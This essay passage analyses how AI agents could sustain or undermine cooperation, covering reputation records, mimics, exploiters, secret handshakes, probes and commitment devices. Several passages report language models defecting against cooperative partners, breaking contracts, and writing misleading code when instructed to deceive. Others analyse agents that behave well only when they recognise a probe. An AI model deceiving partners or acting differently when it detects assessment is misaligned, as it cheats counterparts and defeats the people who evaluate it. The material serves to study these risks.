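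*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes binding an agent's identity to a person or company that is legally answerable for it. This link addresses both new names and copies, because an agent with a new name would still be traceable to the same owner. It works only as well as the checks on owners, since a dishonest owner might register a new company. The paper also proposes identifiers for individual agents, which would show which copy did what. Identifiers alone do little against new names if an owner can get as many as it likes.

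False reports are harder to deal with, because an agent's record can be wrong even when its identity is certain. Suppose agents can look up 80% of records. If fake praise hides half of the bad ones, e rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and 1 − e/a is 0.4, still above the required one-third. If instead false accusations spoil a quarter of the cooperators' good records, a falls to 0.8 and 1 − e/a is 0.75, which also meets the condition. With both kinds of false report, 1 − e/a drops to 0.25 and cooperators do worse than defectors.

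In the experiment with invented histories, current models readily responded to fabricated evidence, though they had no reason to suspect it. A platform can require both sides to sign for each deal to prevent reviews of deals that never took place. But two copies of an agent with the same owner can sign for deals with each other, and a signature doesn't settle who was at fault when a real deal goes wrong. Tewolde and colleagues note that in a reputation system everyone else has to judge such disputes correctly.

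Even an honest record can be out of date. If one of the property firms replaces its model or adds a line to its instructions, the agent keeps its name and its good record but may behave quite differently. GPT-5 Mini, for example, was far less cooperative than GPT-4o mini. An update may also change whom an agent considers worth helping, since Pires and colleagues found very different assessment rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

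Chan and colleagues also propose certification, in which someone verifies claims about an agent's properties. A counterpart could tell whether an agent's record still applied if the certificate named the model version and confirmed that the instructions were unchanged. The platform would then have to decide what an update does to the record. Wiping it would give defectors a new start with every update, but keeping it would let a new agent benefit from its predecessor's good conduct. The platform could instead keep the old entries and give them less weight, but then an agent updated every month would never have much of a record.

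## Agents that assess others or pass assessment in order to defect

An agent may build a good record, make a friendly promise or pass a probe only because it plans to defect when more is at stake. A mimic is a defector that behaves like a cooperator while others assess it. An exploiter assesses others to find cooperators it can defect against. Suppose a dishonest property firm wants other firms' halves of land registers without sending its own. Its agent is a mimic if it sends small batches of records to win a stranger's trust, then withholds the main file. It is an exploiter if it studies fifty strangers to find the one most likely to send its half.

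Exploiters assess others to find cooperators they can defect against, while mimics pass assessment as cooperators and then defect. One agent can do both, but cooperators need different protection in each case. More accurate assessment keeps mimics out, but it may help exploiters by making cooperators easier to find.

### What an exploiter gains from assessment

In a single encounter, an exploiter that already has a partner gains nothing by assessing that partner, because the exploiter will keep its half of the register whatever it learns.

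Assessing others helps an exploiter only if it can choose whom to meet. In the earlier example, where half the agents are conditional cooperators with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-acceptance rate of 0.2, a defector that meets agents at random earns 0.3 per encounter. If a single exploiter judges others as accurately as the cooperators do and deals only with agents that seem cooperative, 80% of its partners will be cooperators, and it will earn 0.8 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.48. That is 60% more than the random defector earns, but less than the 0.7 that cooperators earn in this population, because most of the cooperators it chooses refuse to help it. If the cooperators helped everybody, the exploiter would earn 2.4.

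Even then, it needs to be choosy only if encounters are limited. A defector never loses anything by meeting someone, so if approaching strangers took nothing off its payoff, it could skip the assessment and try them all. If each encounter deducted 0.5, this exploiter would end with a small loss and the cooperators with 0.2.

In a repeated game, an exploiter also has a reason to assess its current partner. Defecting in every round earns 3 each time against an unconditional cooperator, but 3 only once against an agent that retaliates. Agents that visibly forgive everything are therefore the easiest victims, and the defectors targeted them in the partner-choice experiment by Son and colleagues.

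### How many mimics cooperators can withstand

With a hit rate of 0.8 and the land-register payoffs, the earlier condition a(b − c) > e·b becomes 1.6 > 3e, so cooperators cannot persist once e, the rate at which they accept defectors, exceeds about 0.53. If they accept 20% of ordinary defectors, e is 0.2, well below the limit. But they accept perfect mimics as often as they accept each other, which raises e to 0.8, above the limit.

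Suppose perfect mimics make up a share m of the population and the rest are conditional cooperators. The average payoffs are:

- Cooperator: 0.8 × (3(1 − m) − 1)
- Mimic: 0.8 × 3(1 − m)

A mimic receives as much help as a cooperator but gives none. The cooperator gives up 0.8 by helping in 80% of its encounters, so the mimic always earns 0.8 more.

| Share of mimics | Cooperator's payoff | Mimic's payoff | Average for everyone |
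|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.6 | – | 1.6 |
| **1/4** | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| **1/2** | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| **2/3** | 0 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| **9/10** | −0.56 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The average gain across all agents is 1.6(1 − m), so a population with 10% mimics loses 10% of its gains, and the gains vanish only when every agent is a mimic. But mimics earn more than cooperators at every value of m, so if owners copy whichever agents earn most, the population moves steadily towards all mimics.

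Cooperators that know how common mimics are would stop helping earlier, when m reaches 2/3 and a favourably judged stranger has only a one in three chance of cooperating. Cooperation would then end even though a third of the agents were still willing to cooperate, and mimics would earn nothing either.

An assessor's average error rate can hide this danger. Suppose nine in ten defectors are clumsy and cooperators accept only 20% of them, while the tenth is a perfect mimic. The average false-acceptance rate is 0.26, well below 0.53. But in a population made up almost entirely of cooperators, clumsy defectors earn 0.6, cooperators 1.6 and mimics 2.4. Owners will copy the mimics, and the average will soon rise. Anyone testing an assessor should therefore measure how often it accepts the best available mimic.

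### Green beards

Biologists have worried about mimics since the 1960s. William Hamilton considered a gene that gives its carrier a visible marker, lets the carrier recognise that marker in others, and makes the carrier help those that have it. Richard Dawkins later imagined the marker as a green beard, and such genes are now called green-beard genes.

The green-beard problem arises when a "falsebeard" gene keeps the marker but suppresses the helping behavior. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* treats this as a challenge to theories that explain human cooperation through emotional markers, which would include Frank's account of blushing.

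Both green beards and cheating exist in nature. *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* identifies a gene that makes yeast cells stick to other cells carrying it, forming clumps that protect them from stress. When the researchers grew these cells with cells that lacked the gene, the non-carriers directly harmed the carriers.

One protection is to make the marker inseparable from the helping behaviour. According to *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects*, selection favours cheaters unless the same gene, or a set of tightly linked genes, produces both. An equivalent for AI agents would be a signal that an agent cannot send without binding itself to cooperate.

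Slime moulds suggest that cheats can also be kept in check by their failures with each other. *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* reports that mutants with the gene switched off cheat when mixed with normal cells, but only if they still carry a matching signal. When the mutants develop only with each other, they produce few spores, which probably eliminates them over time. Mimics in the land-register game earn nothing from each other, but under random matching they meet cooperators just as often as cooperators do, so these failures never put them at a disadvantage.

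### The secret handshake

The economist Arthur Robson used the same idea to show how cooperation might start among defectors. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990), a mutant sends a signal that doesn't lower its payoff and looks for the same signal in its opponent. This signal is now known as the secret handshake.

In the land-register game, suppose everyone defects and earns 0. A few new agents then begin their messages with an unusual phrase and send their half only to agents that also use it. They earn 0 with ordinary defectors and 2 with each other. Because they never earn less than the defectors, they can spread without the minimum share of cooperators that the model of mistaken judgements required.

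Then another mutant copies the phrase but keeps its half no matter whom it meets. It gets 3 from each handshaker, 1 more than the handshakers get from each other, so it spreads in turn until the phrase is no longer a sign of cooperation. Robson concluded that a handshake can produce the better outcome in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma only temporarily.

A handshake is much safer in a stag hunt because nobody gains by faking the signal, so the improvement it brings can last. Robson also thought handshakes made it seem inevitable that cooperation would eventually evolve in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

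After the impostors win, a new group can arise with a different handshake, as Wiseman and Yilankaya pointed out in their 1999 working paper, *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*. Play then cycles between cooperation and defection, and they found that cooperation occurs half the time on average as mutations become extremely rare. The abstract of the later journal version gives only "a positive fraction of the time", so the figure of one half may depend on details of the model. In simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation could still last for long periods. It did best when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection and a lone defector gained little extra, though in some cases raising the lone defector's payoff led to more cooperation.

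AI agents could go through these cycles much faster than genes do. An owner can add a new phrase to their agent's instructions in seconds, and a dishonest owner can copy the phrase as soon as their own agent sees it. Using such a phrase as a handshake therefore helps cooperators only briefly, unless they can keep it from outsiders.

### When deceiving takes effort

Mimics might do worse if pretending to cooperate took some effort. Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026) explored this in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, using a two-stage donation game. Each player first signals that it will cooperate or stays silent, then sees whether the other player signalled and chooses its move. This allows eight strategies, including an honest conditional cooperator that signals and helps only those that signal, and a deceiver that signals and always defects.

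Song and colleagues charged a reasoning cost to every strategy except two: always signalling and cooperating, and staying silent and defecting. They measured it as a fraction of what each player earns from mutual cooperation, so a cost of 0.1 is a tenth of that payoff. When players met at random, defection won. The researchers then placed 40,000 players on a square grid, where each played its four neighbours and sometimes copied one that was doing better. With a benefit six times the cost of helping, the results were these:

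| Reasoning cost | Outcome on the grid |
|---|---|
| **0.02** | Seven strategies coexist and sustain a fair amount of cooperation |
| **0.1** | Deceivers thrive and cooperation is low |
| **0.18** | Deceivers cannot survive and cooperation dominates |
| **Above 0.25** | Cooperation collapses |

When the payoff penalty for reasoning is 0.1, three strategies replace one another in a cycle across the grid. Honest conditional cooperators replace silent defectors. Deceivers then replace the conditional cooperators, who trust the deceivers' signals. Silent defectors replace the deceivers in turn, because they do equally well against other defectors without the penalty. At 0.18, the penalty is too high for deceivers, but honest conditional cooperators survive and keep breaking up the areas held by defectors, which makes room for unconditional cooperators. Above 0.25, the conditional cooperators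 disappear too, leaving the unconditional cooperators unprotected.

Song and colleagues put the range in which deceivers thrive at roughly 0.08 to 0.2, which includes their example of recovery at 0.18. This leaves a fairly narrow range in which deception is too costly but honest discrimination is not.

The study also included a strategy that earlier work had left out, which stays silent, defects against agents that signal good intentions and cooperates with those that don't. It still helped sustain cooperation on the grid when the benefit of cooperation was about fifty times the cost. At that ratio, four strategies displaced one another in a cycle, so none took over.

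These results give the property firms little reassurance. Cooperation was widespread on the grid only when the benefit was at least about 4.3 times the cost, and in the land-register game it is three times. A platform where any agent can approach any other also resembles random matching more than a grid. It is also unclear whether deceiving would take a language model any extra effort, since writing "I'll send my half tonight" takes the same few words whether or not it is true.

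### People who expect cooperation and defect

In experiments with people, the clearest sign of exploitation is that a player predicts the partner will cooperate and then defects. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played social dilemmas with either a human or an AI agent. People did not distrust the AI agents, yet they cooperated less with them than with humans. Fear of being exploited cannot easily explain that difference, so some players were probably taking advantage of a partner they expected to cooperate. This behavior may be partly cultural, since people in Japan have cooperated with artificial agents as much as with humans in similar games.

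A more recent result is less worrying. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), 236 people played a public goods game in groups of three humans and one program, which the researchers introduced as either a human or an AI. Each person then played a single prisoner's dilemma with someone described as a member of the group and predicted that partner's choice. The label made no significant difference to cooperation in either game.

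Nearly half of the participants expected cooperation and cooperated, and about a quarter expected defection and defected. Between 10% and 20% expected cooperation but defected, and a similar share expected defection but cooperated. So roughly 17% to 30% of those who expected cooperation chose to exploit it.

That is far below the 84% who defected in Shafir and Tversky's experiment after learning that their opponent had cooperated. The two figures measure different things, however. Shafir and Tversky's players knew their opponent's move, whereas a prediction may partly reflect the player's own plans, because people who mean to cooperate often assume that others will too. Mutzner and colleagues also showed players only their group's total contributions, so nobody could have identified a particular partner as easy to exploit.

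In *Playing Against the Machine*, people cooperated at high rates with a reliably cooperative AI after chatting with it, but those games were repeated. Some people will probably exploit an agent known to cooperate with everyone, though existing experiments aren't enough to estimate precisely how many.

### What AI agents do

Few experiments show AI agents assessing a counterpart and then defecting, and the closest ones each cover only part of this process.

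In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a language model played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against programs with fixed strategies. The prompt told it only that there was a good chance of another round. After each sentence of the model's written reasoning, the researchers estimated how strongly it believed that its opponent always cooperated and how likely it was to defect. In their example, from round 14 of a game against a program that did always cooperate, the estimated likelihood of defection rose sharply once the model had settled on the belief that it would.

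The model assessed its opponent and then exploited it, as a player that cares only about its own points should. An unconditional cooperator never retaliates, so defecting against it doesn't lose the player any points later. This is only one example, though, and the model had not chosen its opponent.

Agents also break agreements with cooperative partners. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had language models act as customers and suppliers that make contracts and then decide whether to honour them. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made more profit than a cooperative reference program by defecting against a cooperative customer in up to 42% of games. The models kept breaking contracts even when the chance of being able to meet the terms rose from 55% to 95%, so inability alone does not explain the defections.

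A preliminary analysis, which used a language model to help read the agents' reasoning, classed 93.6% of the customers' defections as deliberate, but only 55.6% of the suppliers'. Almost half of the suppliers' breaches may have been mistakes. When a partner defected, the same agents responded in kind in 89.5% to 100% of relevant games, so they were good at protecting themselves. The results don't show whether the agents broke contracts because they had judged the partner to be cooperative, or would have broken them with anyone.

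Models can also pose as cooperative when told to. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), agents wrote programs that their opponents could read. Some agents were told to deceive where it helped, including by making their code misleading. Their programs contained the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints. Agents told to avoid deception focused on countermeasures. A readable program is therefore more reliable evidence than a promise only if the reader can work out what the code actually does, and a dishonest agent will try to make that hard.

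A direct test would let each agent examine several strangers, choose one and play a single prisoner's dilemma with it. If agents that defect choose cooperators more often than chance, they are using assessment to exploit others. To test for mimicry, researchers could tell some agents that a trial will decide whether they get a larger deal, and see whether good behaviour in the trial still predicts good behaviour afterwards.

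### Probes that look like the real thing

A mimic has to know when others are assessing it. Suppose it recognises a probe with probability d and behaves well when it does. When it misses one, it acts like an ordinary defector, which cooperators accept 20% of the time. Its overall false-acceptance rate is then

e = 0.8d + 0.2(1 − d) = 0.2 + 0.6d.

This stays below 0.53 as long as the mimic recognises fewer than 56% of probes, so probes can be useful even if the mimic recognises some of them.

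Using several probes can make up for weaker disguises. If the mimic recognises 80% of probes, the false-acceptance rate e is 0.68 for a single probe, which is too high for cooperators to stay ahead. If an agent must pass three probes, e falls to about 0.31 and the hit rate to 0.51, and cooperators stay ahead. But they then turn away almost half of the other cooperators, so even in a population with hardly any defectors they earn about 1.0 instead of 1.6. The calculation assumes that recognising one probe doesn't help a mimic recognise the next. If all three come from the same published test, the extra two may add almost nothing.

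A mimic that can't tell whether it is facing a probe may behave well in case it is. Suppose helping always lowers its payoff by 1, and failing a probe loses it a later exchange in which it would have received 3. If a share q of its encounters are probes, defecting gains it 1 and loses it 3q on average, so cooperating is better when more than one encounter in three is a probe. The mimic then cooperates in real encounters too, and what it would do unobserved no longer matters to its partners.

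Probing an agent with tests works only if the agent can't distinguish them from the real encounter. An agent that plans to defect could behave well with every small batch of records and wait for the complete register. It wouldn't need to be good at detecting tests, because it could decide by the size of the file. Some probes would therefore have to offer a complete register, and somebody would have to bear the loss when an agent takes it.

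### Signals that cost defectors more

A perfect mimic earns 0.8 more than a cooperator, so a signal must lower a mimic's payoff by at least 0.8 more than a cooperator's to remove the advantage. A signal that lowers everyone's payoff by 0.5 leaves the gap unchanged, with cooperators earning 1.1 and rare mimics earning 1.9.

An agent's past help to others is a promising signal because cooperators would have given it anyway. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes a model by Hopkins in which altruistic behaviour is the costly signal and brings better partners. But a record of good conduct protects cooperators only if agents have to keep renewing it. In the land-register game, a mimic that had to help one stranger before each encounter would give up 1 to gain 0.8, so it would do better to stop pretending. If helping once gave it access to two encounters, it would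 gain 1.6 and come out 0.6 ahead.

Honest agents don't always have to give something up to make their signals credible, though. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, constructed examples in which signals stay honest without such a sacrifice, even though the two sides' interests conflict. AI agents could do something similar by putting down deposits that cooperators would get back and mimics would lose, much as mimics would owe compensation for breaking a contract. In both cases, someone must be able to tell who broke the deal.

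### Continued dealings

If the partners may meet again, a mimic that defects gives up future help. By the earlier calculation for repeated exchanges, when the chance of another round is 80%, cooperators that stop helping after a first defection earn more than mimics that defect immediately, as long as mimics make up less than seven-eighths of the population. When the chance is 50%, that limit falls to half.

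These figures assume that a mimic has no one else to exploit after it loses a partner. A mimic that can find a new victim straight away gets 3 in every round, while a loyal cooperator gets 2, so the prospect of continued dealings doesn't deter it. For repeated dealings to deter defection, a platform has to keep new partners scarce or let them learn of past defections.

A mimic that knows when the relationship will end can also cooperate until the last round and then defect, as Gemini 3 Pro did in Affonso's games. Repetition still limits the damage, because the victim has already gained from the earlier rounds, whereas in a single encounter it loses 1.

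### Commitments that others can see

In Ao and Wu's model, each person chooses between a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained AI, which can cooperate or defect. People are either selfish or conditional cooperators. Before two people play a single prisoner's dilemma, each can see which AI the other has chosen, but not which type of person the other is.

A selfish person can choose the moral AI to look trustworthy, but the AI will then cooperate, so the choice deceives no one. Mimicry is impossible because the signal and the behaviour are inseparable. Green-beard genes can survive only under the same condition.

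The case of exploiters is different, as an example shows. Suppose the model uses the land-register payoffs, except that conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at 4 instead of 2. Without any moral AI, they cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. At 40%, everybody defects and earns 0.

Once the moral AI is available, 62.5% of the conditional cooperators, a quarter of the population, choose it. Their commitment reassures the other conditional cooperators, who now cooperate with them. Selfish people also see the commitment and defect against those who made it. The average material payoff is 0.75 for selfish people and 0.31 for conditional cooperators. Both groups are better off than before, but the selfish group gains more.

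Ao and Wu then let people's preferences change, with those that bring higher material payoffs becoming more common. The share of conditional cooperators falls from 40% to 20%, at which point the moral AI is no longer worth choosing and nobody chooses it. Without the moral AI, their share would have stayed at 40%, but they would never have cooperated. Ao and Wu call the technology "self-liquidating" because its success removes the people who wanted it.

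Imperfections in the commitment change where the decline stops, but not the overall direction. If people see the other side's AI only 80% of the time, the commitment reassures fewer partners and people abandon it sooner, so the decline stops at 25%. If the AI's restriction fails 10% of the time, its users can occasionally defect while still appearing committed. That makes the moral AI slightly more attractive, and the decline continues to about 19%.

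Letting people refuse to deal makes a larger difference. Suppose either side can walk away for a payoff of 0 after seeing the other's AI. In one equilibrium, everyone chooses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. Selfish people go along because they would otherwise be shut out, and everyone earns 2. But selfish people do better in other equilibria, and conditional cooperators don't earn more than selfish people in any of them. A platform could help by admitting only committed agents, so that its users don't have to arrive at that rule themselves.

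The moral AI is also unusually vulnerable to defection, because it must help even a partner it can see is free to defect. An agent could avoid this by committing to cooperate only with agents bound by the same commitment, like the program that sends its half only to exact copies of itself.

All of this depends on whether others can check the commitment. Ao and Wu point to the Agent2Agent Protocol, an emerging standard that requires an agent to publish a card with details such as its provider, version and capabilities. The card doesn't yet certify what the agent is unable to do. Without that certification, an unconstrained agent can claim to be a moral one, so cooperators still have to detect mimics.
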